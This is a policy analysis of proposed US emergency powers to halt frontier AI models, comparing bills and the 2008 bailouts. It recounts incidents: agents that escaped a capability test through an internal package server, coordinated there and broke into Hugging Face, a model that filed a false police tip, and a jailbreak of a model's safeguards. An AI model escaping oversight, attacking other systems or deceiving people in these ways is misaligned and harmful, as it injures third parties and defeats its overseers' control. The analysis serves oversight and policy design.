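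The trigger is otherwise very wide, because only the event involving deaths or damage requires a minimum level of harm. A coding assistant that rewrites a test so its faulty program passes is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. If it did this on a customer's computer rather than in a structured test, the Secretary could call it a loss of control. Officials might therefore find a covered incident for almost any widely used model.

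The main restraint would then be that the ordered action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary could order the company to stop running the model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down completely. The company would also have to preserve the weights and the records of what the model did, which would help investigators and allow the service to be restored.

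### Acting on a foreseen harm

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text of 22 July, gives the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary can use it after finding that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's release or internal use, presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must first consult a new under secretary for AI security but can overrule that official.

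The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

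The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which is broader than the ordinary meaning of "imminent" as about to happen. A risk can be present long before any harm occurs, just as a building without fire exits is dangerous even when nobody expects a fire soon. Read literally, the definition would allow an order against any frontier model that already carries a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, though a court might still give "imminent" some of its ordinary meaning. Drafters could limit the power to emergencies by requiring that the harm itself be near.

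The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A longer-lasting final order requires a written finding that states the facts and the main reasons.

Section 8 covers more stages of a model's development and use than the Kill Switch Act does. An order could stop a training run before the model exists, or stop a company from using a finished model on its own work. The European Commission's power to withdraw models generally covers neither. The Secretary could also limit an order to certain people, purposes or means of access, or make it depend on safeguards. An order might bar anonymous users from a model's hacking functions until the developer installed a particular filter. Section 8 would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model's training or use, but not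 seize the model or make the developer hand over its weights.

The July text applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Commerce may raise that threshold by regulation but may not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law before officials could use section 8 against them.

### Who would have to obey, and the penalties

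The Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it operates a powerful AI system, offers that system through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. A cloud company that sells access to a model could meet these conditions, but one that only rents machines to a developer probably would not.

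The revenue condition could make it unclear whether the act covers new models. A model released in June earned nothing in the previous calendar year, so its developer might argue that the act did not yet apply. Homeland Security would reply that "such technology" means the company's whole range of powerful models, which is the more sensible reading. The Secretary could also clarify the definition by regulation, ideally before an emergency. The condition also makes it doubtful that the act covers a model its developer has never offered to anyone else.

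Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no revenue test. An order binds the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A cloud company that knowingly kept supplying computers for a banned training run could break the law even if the order did not name the company. The Commerce Department would gain something close to a power to suspend American developers' access to compute, which no existing American statute clearly provides.

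Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order under section 8 also covers later versions of the model that the developer makes by further training, by compressing the model or by merging it with another. It also covers any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs or weights. A company therefore could not escape an order by making small changes to a model and renaming it. But the clause would not bind a stranger who had downloaded published weights, or a foreign rival that had copied the model's answers, because neither would be acting in concert with the developer.

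| | AI Kill Switch Act, 13 July | FRONTIER Act, 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for violating an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
| Criminal penalty | None | For wilful violations, up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million |
| Who can face penalties | The covered company | Anyone the order binds, and anyone who wilfully brings about a violation |

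The prison term may matter more than the fines. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford fines of $20 million a day if it thought an order was wrong and expected to win in court. Its executives are less likely to risk prison. In June 2026, the threat of criminal prosecution helped persuade Anthropic to obey an order whose legal basis was weak. Criminal penalties therefore make companies obey emergency orders faster and more reliably, including mistaken ones.

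### The exclusivity clause and how an agency might avoid it

The July text of the FRONTIER Act tries to prevent officials from switching to a looser statute, as the Treasury did when it used its currency fund in 2008. It makes section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may limit a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law can authorise such a limit unless it expressly refers to section 8. If officials issue an order outside the section, the developer can ignore it and sue.

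An agency could probably avoid the clause by giving another reason for its action. The clause applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, but only if officials take it "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could instead say that it was keeping technology from a foreign military intelligence service, or that a model threatened national security in a way that fell short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

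This gives officials an incentive to play down the danger. If they say they believe a disaster is close, they must give their reasons, offer a hearing and accept an expiry date. They can avoid all three by describing the same danger as less serious and sending an is-informed letter under export law.

A developer could argue in court that the stated reason was a pretext. The words "in substantial part" would help the developer if officials had several motives. American courts sometimes reject false explanations. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed contrived. But the challengers in that case had extensive internal records. A company that receives a short letter without reasons has much less to show a judge, and it would have to decide whether to obey while it looked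 for more evidence.

Drafters could close most of the gap by making the clause depend on what the order does. The clause could make Section 8 the only authority for any emergency order that limits a frontier model because of its capabilities, whatever level of harm officials expect. Congress would need to exempt ordinary export controls, such as a ban on sending weights to a named foreign buyer, because the clause would otherwise remove powers that have little to do with emergencies.

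The clause could also interfere with the Kill Switch Act, which does not mention section 8. If Congress passed both July texts unchanged, Homeland Security could still issue an order in response to an incident that had already happened, but a developer might challenge the order if its main purpose was to prevent a larger incident in the future.

### The newer proposals

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that were before Congress in early December: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

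Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. It was the only bipartisan bill of the three, because Maloy is a Republican. Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", along with civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Wording like that would require the danger to be immediate as well as serious, whereas the FRONTIER Act's definition leaves unclear whether it must be immediate.

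The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. It would also let Commerce's model-testing office limit how fast a developer's AI capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but criticise the 18-month wait before most of its measures take effect. The Commerce Secretary, however, could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, so for more than a year officials could stop a model without the evaluations meant to show when a stop was justified.

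Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a licensing system like this, a model stays unavailable until the developer satisfies officials, who need not prove an emergency, whereas an emergency authority leaves the model available unless officials find a reason to stop it. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which the Center for American Progress also regards as licensing in practice. A licence does little about a danger that appears after it is granted unless officials can also suspend it.

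*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a different draft that Senate negotiators had been working on in September. The draft combined a power to block models with a legal duty of care for AI companies. It would have overridden state AI laws, whereas none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

Anthropic was circulating its own bill in Congress when *Politico* published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold was 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop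 a dangerous release than it is today. Officials can now send a letter and defend it later, but the draft would require them to convince a court before they could block a release.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a rule because it had lost two products to an order that no judge had seen. But the idea is not extreme, since American law already requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ask a federal court to act against an imminently hazardous product. The objection that going to court takes too long is stronger for AI, because a model can be copied or misused before the lawyers file their briefs.

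California lawmakers introduced a package of bills on 7 December that would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Even the July text of the FRONTIER Act might have allowed a state rule on shutdown plans, because shutdown was not one of the three areas it closed to the states.

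### The June 2026 order under each proposal

According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Commerce issued its 12 June order after Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards, but the order cited only an undisclosed national security concern. Officials had not reported any attack that used the researchers' technique.

| Proposal | Would it have allowed the order on 12 June? | Deciding point |
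|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, 13 July | Probably not | Nothing had happened outside testing |
| FRONTIER Act, 22 July | Probably, as a provisional order | How dangerous the jailbreak looked that day |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Arguably | Whether the danger was immediate |
| MONITOR Act | Only if officials could suspend an approval | The jailbreak emerged after release |
| Anthropic's draft | Only if a judge agreed | Proof that a catastrophe was imminent |

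Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have struggled to identify a covered incident. Nobody had died, and Fable had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything. It had followed user instructions that it should have refused, which is a failure of safeguards rather than a case of a model pursuing its own goal. Amazon's work also looked like the structured testing that the bill excludes. But the act would not have protected Anthropic, because it has no exclusivity clause and Commerce could have sent the same letter under export law.

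Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary could probably have issued a provisional order. After hearing that a model with exceptional hacking ability had lost its safeguards, an official could reasonably form a preliminary view that it might help someone cause $1 billion of damage. The order could lawfully have singled out foreign nationals, because section 8 allows restrictions on categories of people. But the Secretary would have had to describe the danger, the conditions for ending the order and any possible fix. Lutnick's letter included none of these details. With them, Anthropic might have offered to switch off Fable's cybersecurity functions and keep the rest running.

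A final order would have been harder to justify. Anthropic argued that other companies' models could find the same flaws, and two parts of the bill suggest different answers on whether that matters. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic, since anyone could use the other models. But an exclusion for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that the other models' abilities are irrelevant. Anthropic's other argument, that the flaws were already public, fits the exclusion better. Commerce would have needed evidence that the jailbreak could unlock something more dangerous than Amazon had found.

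The exclusivity clause might not have stopped the letter that Commerce sent. Lutnick cited provisions on military intelligence and emerging technologies, neither of which mentions a catastrophe. Anthropic could have pointed to the public statement by Sacks, the presidential adviser, that the jailbreak had prompted the order. Commerce could have replied that the jailbreak was a serious security problem but not a catastrophic one. If a judge had accepted this, Commerce could still have used export law to issue its order, which had no end date.

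The OpenAI incident the following month, by contrast, fits the Kill Switch Act's definition of lost control well, because agents that escape a test and attack another company are pursuing a goal their developer did not intend. OpenAI could argue that the incident began in structured testing, but the attack on Hugging Face took place outside it. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have had to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The attack itself came nowhere near either threshold, but officials could have pointed to what 700 uncontrolled agents might do next.

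### Broad or narrow wording

The 2008 crisis gives some support to broad triggers. Loose wording let the Fed lend to AIG and let the Treasury switch from buying mortgage assets to buying bank shares. By contrast, the refinancing scheme for homeowners had many detailed conditions and attracted very few applicants.

A list of AI dangers will also leave some out. The July FRONTIER text excludes any fall in the value of shares from its definition of property damage. If trading agents set off a stock market crash that destroyed $1 trillion of share value, those losses would not count towards the $1 billion threshold. The Kill Switch Act refers to "economic damages" and has no such exclusion, so it might cover a crash, but only after it had happened.

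The case for narrow triggers is stronger for AI than it was for banks because the AI statutes would let officials order developers to stop, whereas a vague lending clause mostly let them help firms that wanted help. If the trigger for a stop order is vague, officials can threaten any developer without issuing an order, as Kessler's July remark about Commerce's "tools" suggests. The more situations the trigger might cover, the harder it is for a company to refuse officials' demands.

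Vague wording also left investors guessing in 2008 about which firms the Fed would rescue. Hospitals and businesses that build on AI models similarly need some idea of what might make a model unavailable. Casualty and damage figures help a little, but under the FRONTIER Act they describe a predicted disaster, so two honest officials could estimate very different numbers for the same jailbreak.

A narrow trigger restrains officials only if they cannot use another law instead. The Kill Switch Act would bar Homeland Security from acting on a forecast but leave Commerce free to do so under export law. The FRONTIER Act has a wide trigger and an exclusivity clause meant to keep officials from using other laws. This is the better design if Congress can repair the clause, because officials could respond to a danger nobody had listed but would still have to give their reasons.

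The wording that introduces the Kill Switch Act's list of actions deserves as much attention as the trigger. Under the Act, an order "may include" actions such as ending access or shutting a model down, so the listed actions are only examples. A future Secretary could rely on that wording to order something Congress never discussed, such as giving a government agency control of the model. In 2008, the Treasury relied on the phrase "including, but not limited to" to treat carmakers as financial institutions. If the sponsors want to allow only the listed actions and milder versions of them, the bill should say so.

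## How fast must an AI emergency power work?

An AI system that escapes control can do most of its damage within a day. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of its systems to having administrator access across several groups of servers. A government could not have stopped them even with a perfectly drafted emergency statute, because nobody yet knew whose agents they were. Detection was the slowest stage of the response, and the bills before Congress do little to speed it up.

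### Five stages and how long they take

Someone must first detect the problem and report it. Officials then decide what to do and issue a legal order, and the developer or host carries it out. The 2026 incidents and the 2008 crisis give measured times for each stage.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Bear Stearns knew at once that it was running out of cash | OpenAI, almost 8 days; Anthropic's false police tip, 72 days |
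| Reporting | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after its first alert | Anthropic told the police after 9 days |
| Decision | The Fed agreed to lend to Bear Stearns overnight | TARP took about two weeks because Congress had to pass a law |
| Legal order | Britain's freeze on Landsbanki took effect 10 minutes after the Treasury ordered it | Paulson called in the banks 10 days after TARP became law |
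| Technical compliance | Anthropic withdrew two models the same evening | OpenAI shut down the last known copy of a research model 10 days after its first alert |

Officials who already have a suitable power can decide overnight. If they need a new law, the decision may take longer than all the other stages combined.

The Fed also had an advantage with Bear Stearns that AI officials may lack. Detection and reporting took almost no time because the firm needed a loan by morning and had every reason to call the authorities. An AI developer that expects an order to stop has less reason to report an incident quickly.

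### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. OpenAI explained in a technical report in August that many agents tried to find the answers to these tasks online. They had no direct internet access, but they reached it through an internal server that stored software packages. They also used that server as a message board to share what they had learned. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the agents ran without the safeguards in its public products.

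OpenAI had several earlier chances to catch the agents. They first reached outside websites through the package server on 26 May. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had taken the server down, staff noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They had a rebuilt server running within six hours, but two days later agents were using it to reach the internet again. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

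The agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Over the next two days they ran code on 41 of the processes that handle users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 12:03 on 19 July, and that alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

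On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. By 23 July OpenAI had locked the research model's weights and reported that everything using that family of models had stopped. But it had missed one little-used copy, which it shut down on 29 July.

Hugging Face had noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The company had already told law enforcement, but it did not know which model was behind the attack. When OpenAI called four days later, Hugging Face said that the address of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its own investigation. An office that collected reports from victims as well as developers might have connected the two cases sooner.

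### What the reporting deadlines would have changed

Most of the proposed reporting rules apply to developers, and the clock starts when the developer learns of an incident. If each rule had covered the Hugging Face attack and the clock had started on 20 July, the reports would have been due on these dates.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 53, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 21 July |
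| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 23 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | 27 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | 4 August |

The agents' main attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, so even the shortest deadline would have come a week too late to prevent it. Officials who learned of the incident by 23 July could still have asked OpenAI to search for other copies of the model. Under the 15-day rule, they might have learned of it only after OpenAI had shut down the last copy.

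Legislators have been shortening the deadlines for reporting incidents. The draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Three of the act's four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm, according to the same source, which means companies would also have to report near misses. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would also have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours, the business news site PYMNTS reported.

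Another deadline in the FRONTIER Act looks far too long. The act would require the largest developers to hire independent organisations to check their safety measures. A checker that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Representative Trahan. OpenAI's agents could have taken over Hugging Face's servers five times in that period. It would be reasonable to require a checker that finds such a risk to phone the Secretary the same day.

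A short deadline helps even less when the company takes months to notice the incident. On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's site for unsolved murders, posing as someone who might have seen a suspect. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

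Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police on 7 October. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a homicide investigator, but the department still called the delay "unacceptable". A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total from 81 days to 75. Harmless incidents are easier to overlook than serious ones, so 72 days is probably not a typical detection time for a dangerous event. The delay of almost eight days in the Hugging Face case is more worrying, because the agents were attacking another company throughout the first weekend.

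Better monitoring would save much more time. OpenAI has since extended automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. It says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, but even a much less reliable monitor would have been a large improvement. Legislators who want faster responses could therefore require companies to monitor internal tests as well as report incidents promptly.

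### Preparing to act quickly

Officials can write most of an emergency order in advance, leaving blanks for the model, the danger, the users covered and the conditions for lifting the order. This would save perhaps a few hours, but it would also make officials less likely to leave out details under pressure, such as the reasons and end date missing from Commerce's June letter to Anthropic.

They also need to know who can sign if someone is out of reach, as one Fed governor was on the morning of the Bear Stearns loan. In the AI Kill Switch Act, Congress could name deputies for the Secretary of Homeland Security and the two officials the Secretary must consult. It could also let the Secretary act if the others do not answer within, say, two hours.

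Provisional orders, like those in British food law and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, also save time by letting officials act without waiting for a full finding or pretending to be more certain than they are.

Rehearsals would expose problems that are hard to spot in a written plan. In a drill before June 2026, Commerce and Anthropic would have learned that the company could not sort its users by nationality. A drill at OpenAI might have revealed the forgotten copy of its research model. Officials are also reluctant to use an unfamiliar power in a crisis, which may be partly why they did not use their power to wind up large financial firms in March 2023.

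This preparation is useless if the developer cannot stop its own system. No American law requires developers to keep a working ability to intervene, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 90 days to write rules that impose this duty. A covered company would have to be able to carry out every action the act lists for emergency orders, up to a full shutdown. The fine for failing to keep those abilities would be up to $2 million a day, well below the maximum for disobeying an order.

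The U.S. House of Representatives text of 13 July sets no limit on how long a shutdown may take and does not explicitly require drills. It also excuses any "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown system failed during an emergency could argue that the failure was such a defect and avoid a penalty by repairing it within that period.

Homeland Security could fix much of this with rules that require each company to keep a current list of every running copy of its most powerful models and to prove regularly that it can stop all of them within an hour. The bill already requires the department to verify, by audit or inspection, that a company has carried out an order, but testing the shutdown process before an emergency would be more useful.

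### Stops triggered by preset rules

Some incidents may move too fast for any official to decide in time. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada have made this argument about finance. They expect AI trading systems to react to bad news much faster than people do, so a crisis could develop before a central bank has discussed whether to step in. They suggest that central banks, which like to decide case by case, instead set up facilities that respond automatically when market stress reaches a level defined in advance.

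Such a rule could also prevent some crises. Suppose traders know that the central bank will start buying once prices fall by 10 percent. A strategy that makes money only if prices fall by 20 percent is then no longer worth trying, and the central bank may never have to buy anything. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that traders could exploit a badly designed rule.

An automatic stop might have the opposite effect on behaviour, because it takes away access. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after 7 percent. Many traders apparently hurried to sell before trading stopped. The rule ended trading early on two of its first four days, and the regulator abandoned it. AI users who saw a stop coming might similarly rush to finish their work, or to copy what they could, while the model was still available.

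Preset rules will also produce false alarms, since real emergencies are rare. If developers ran 100,000 tests a year and 10 involved a dangerous escape, an excellent monitor might catch nearly all 10 and wrongly flag only one in every thousand harmless tests. It would still produce about 100 false alarms, or about ten for every real one.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much disruption each false alarm causes. Pausing an internal test for an hour causes almost none, so a developer can tolerate a hundred mistakes a year, but withdrawing a model used by millions of people that often would make the model useless. An attacker might also set off a public trigger to take a rival's or an enemy's systems offline.

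OpenAI's new procedures follow this logic for internal work. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds. Regulators could require something similar for internal tests and let a named official decide whether to withdraw a public model.

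### Deciding before the facts are known

A simple formula helps to organise the official's decision. Stopping a model pays when

p × L × a > C

where p is the chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts, L is the loss it would cause, a is the share of that loss that a stop would avert, and C is the cost of stopping.

Suppose officials learn that a newly released model may help criminals attack the banking system. They estimate p at 2 percent and L at $100 billion. Few people have used the model yet, so a stop would avert 80 percent of the loss. The expected benefit is 0.02 × $100 billion × 0.8, or $1.6 billion. If taking the model offline costs its users and developer $50 million a day, a ten-day stop costs $500 million, and the expected net gain is $1.1 billion. With the other figures unchanged, the stop would be worthwhile at any p above about 0.6 percent.

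Delay lets officials improve their estimate of p. Suppose a day of testing would settle whether the danger is real. If officials wait for the result, they avoid the $500 million cost in the 98 percent of cases where there is no danger. In the other 2 percent, criminals have the model for an extra day, and stopping it then averts less harm. A third choice is to stop the model during the day of testing and restore it if the tests find nothing.

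| Choice | Net gain if a day's delay cuts a from 0.8 to 0.3 | Net gain if it cuts a only to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once for ten days | $1.10 billion | $1.10 billion |
| Wait a day, then stop for ten days only if the danger is real | $0.59 billion | $1.39 billion |
| Stop at once, then lift the order after a day unless the danger is real | $1.54 billion | $1.54 billion |

Waiting is better than the ten-day stop only when the danger spreads slowly. The two are equally good if a is about 0.56 after a day's delay. The short provisional stop is better than both because officials can learn nearly as much with the model offline, and a false alarm costs a tenth as much as it would under the ten-day stop. But real tests will rarely settle the matter in a day, and its advantage shrinks if officials keep extending the order while they look for better evidence.

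In the argument over Fable, Anthropic's claim that weaker models could find the same flaws was partly about a. If attackers can switch to another model within minutes, withdrawing Fable prevents very little harm, however serious the danger. For a model whose weights are already public, a may be close to zero.

Officials should be careful with L, the largest number and the hardest to estimate. If someone puts the possible loss at $10 trillion, the same calculation justifies the stop at odds of one in 16,000, and nobody can tell those odds from one in a million on the first afternoon. Officials could then justify stopping almost any model on a rumour. Requiring them to write down their estimate of each quantity, and the evidence for it, would at least let others see this reasoning.

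### Keeping dependent services running

The losses counted in C can include lives as well as money. A hospital might use a model to summarise patients' records and warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. If an order takes the model offline with 90 minutes' notice, as happened to Anthropic's models in June, staff may not realise at first that the warnings have stopped. The same order could interrupt an emergency call centre or the software a power company uses to schedule repairs.

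The AI Kill Switch Act only partly addresses the problem. When Homeland Security writes rules to prepare companies for an emergency, it must consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It must also consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its functions, or move dependent users to a backup or an earlier version. But the clause on emergency orders requires only "proportionate" action, and its list of examples does not include moving users to a backup. The company must notify users of an order "to the extent practicable", so users could easily learn of it only after losing service.

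Drafters could include the same considerations in the emergency clause. Before ordering a full shutdown, an official would have to consider whether a milder measure would work and state how hospitals and similar users would keep operating. This need not take long if officials have already agreed on a list of critical users. In June, Commerce took two weeks to let approved organisations back onto Mythos, and most of the disruption had happened by then.

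Milder measures also have limits. A cap on requests may be enough when thousands of people are misusing a model, since ordinary customers can keep using it at a slower pace. It would do much less against agents that have already escaped to another company's servers. An exemption for hospitals keeps the model running, so an attacker who steals a hospital's login could use it. Officials would need to limit exempt users to the functions they depend on, such as summarising records.

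A fallback model lets officials order a complete stop with less harm. In June, most of Anthropic's customers could move to its older models, which is largely why the shutdown was tolerable. But older models don't help if the order shuts them down too, as it would if officials suspended all of a developer's computing. A second supplier protects against that, although it may run short of capacity if thousands of customers switch to it on the same afternoon.

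The safest fallback is an open-weight model on the customer's own machines, because no order to a developer or cloud company can disable it. During the July attack, Hugging Face staff first asked commercial models to analyse the attackers' activity, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

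Few hospitals have the computers or staff to run a large model themselves, and a weaker replacement may make different mistakes. Software built around one model can also fail when another formats its answers differently. Hospitals would need to test switching to a backup model regularly, as they test backup generators, and train staff to work temporarily without any model. Regulators could begin with services where an interruption might kill someone, since ordinary businesses can usually wait a few days for a model to return.

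## Who reviews an emergency order, and how soon?

Auditors reviewed the 2008 bank rescues within weeks, and their reports changed how the Treasury handled public money. The courts took about seven to nine years to rule on the government's treatment of shareholders in AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and those rulings gave the shareholders almost nothing. The two AI bills of July 2026 rely on courts and notices to Congress, and neither provides for an independent auditor to examine emergency orders. One would let officials keep a model offline for up to 45 days before a court could consider whether the order was lawful.

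### The overseers of the bank rescue fund

Congress told three bodies to watch TARP, the $700 billion rescue fund.

| Overseer | What it could demand | How often it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Special inspector general | Documents, by subpoena, from agencies' contractors and banks; it could also investigate crimes | Every three months |
| Congressional Oversight Panel | Information from federal agencies, but it had no subpoena power | Every 30 days |
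| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The Treasury's records on the fund | At least every 60 days |

GAO published its first report on 2 December 2008, two months after the rescue act passed. The Treasury had already put about $150 billion into banks, but it had no system for checking that they obeyed the act's limits on executive pay and dividends. GAO made nine recommendations, and the Treasury adopted most of them over the following year. It also began collecting monthly lending figures from all the banks in the main programme, as GAO had urged.

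In February 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel, chaired by the law professor Elizabeth Warren, estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) worth about $176 billion. That July the panel found that the first 11 banks to buy back their warrants had paid only 66 percent of its best estimate of the warrants' value. In later sales the Treasury got about 103 percent of the panel's best estimate. Rising share prices alone would not explain the improvement, because they would have raised the panel's estimates too.

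Neil Barofsky, a former federal prosecutor, became special inspector general in December 2008 and wanted banks to report what they did with public money. The Treasury resisted, arguing that a bank could not trace particular dollars. Barofsky's office then surveyed more than 300 banks, and most could describe how the money had helped them. The Treasury eventually agreed to survey banks regularly.

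The office also stopped at least one bad payment. Colonial Bank had conditional approval for $553 million from the fund when investigators uncovered a fraud involving its largest mortgage customer. The Treasury never paid, and the customer's chairman received a 30-year prison sentence.

The overseers had much less influence over policy. All three criticised the Treasury's foreclosure programme, which officials had said would help three to four million homeowners. In December 2010 the panel estimated that the programme would prevent only 700,000 to 800,000 foreclosures. Posner and Vermeule were right that the overseers could not compel the Treasury to do anything. But officials could fix a low price or a missing procedure without admitting that the whole policy was wrong, and they often did so once someone had published the figures.

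Congress had set up nothing comparable for the Fed's emergency loans. The Fed did not name most of the borrowers until December 2010, and GAO's full review came out in July 2011. Both happened only because the Dodd-Frank Act required them, and by then the programmes had stopped lending.

A similar overseer for AI orders would need engineers as well as accountants, and some protection from the officials it examined. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. GAO is better protected because it works for Congress.

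### Starr: an unlawful demand and no damages

Starr International, a company run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, was one of AIG's largest shareholders when the government took 79.9 percent of the insurer. It sued the government in 2011 for tens of billions of dollars. Bernanke, Paulson and Geithner testified at the 37-day trial.

In June 2015 the trial judge, Thomas Wheeler, held that section 13(3) let the Fed charge interest on a loan but did not let it demand ownership of the borrower. He awarded Starr nothing. He reasoned that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless, so the unlawful demand had not cost shareholders anything.

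An appeals court threw out even the finding of illegality in May 2017. It held that Starr could not sue because any claim belonged to AIG, whose directors had decided not to bring one. Almost nine years after the loan, no court had issued a binding ruling on whether the Fed could take a company's shares in return for an emergency loan.

The same reasoning about damages would have a very different effect on a withdrawal order. AIG would have failed if officials had not intervened, but the developer of a popular AI model would have kept earning money from it. A developer that proved an order unlawful, and had a right to compensation, could therefore claim large losses.

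### Collins: a clause that keeps judges out

The 2008 act on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac barred courts from acting to "restrain or affect" their regulator's use of its powers as conservator. In August 2012 the regulator and the Treasury changed the terms of the rescue so that the companies would pay the Treasury nearly all their profits instead of a fixed 10 percent dividend. Shareholders calculated that the change cost the companies at least $124 billion, and argued that a conservator was supposed to preserve a company's assets.

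The Supreme Court rejected that claim in *Collins v. Yellen* in June 2021. The justices held that the change was within the conservator's powers, because the act let it consider the public interest as well as the companies' interests, and that the clause therefore prevented courts from undoing the change. The clause would not have protected a conservator that exceeded its powers.

The Court did hear a constitutional claim about the regulator's structure, and it ruled that the president must be able to dismiss its director at will. But it did not cancel the new terms, so the shareholders did not get the money back. Other shareholders brought a contract claim, and in 2023 a jury awarded them $612 million.

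### A judge with 24 hours

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the government needs a court's approval before it can take over and wind up a large financial firm that does not consent. The Treasury Secretary must file a confidential petition with the federal trial court in Washington, and the firm can oppose it at a closed hearing. The judge may consider only whether the Secretary had reasonable grounds for finding that the firm is a financial company and that it is in default or close to it. The judge may not consider whether the firm's failure would endanger the economy.

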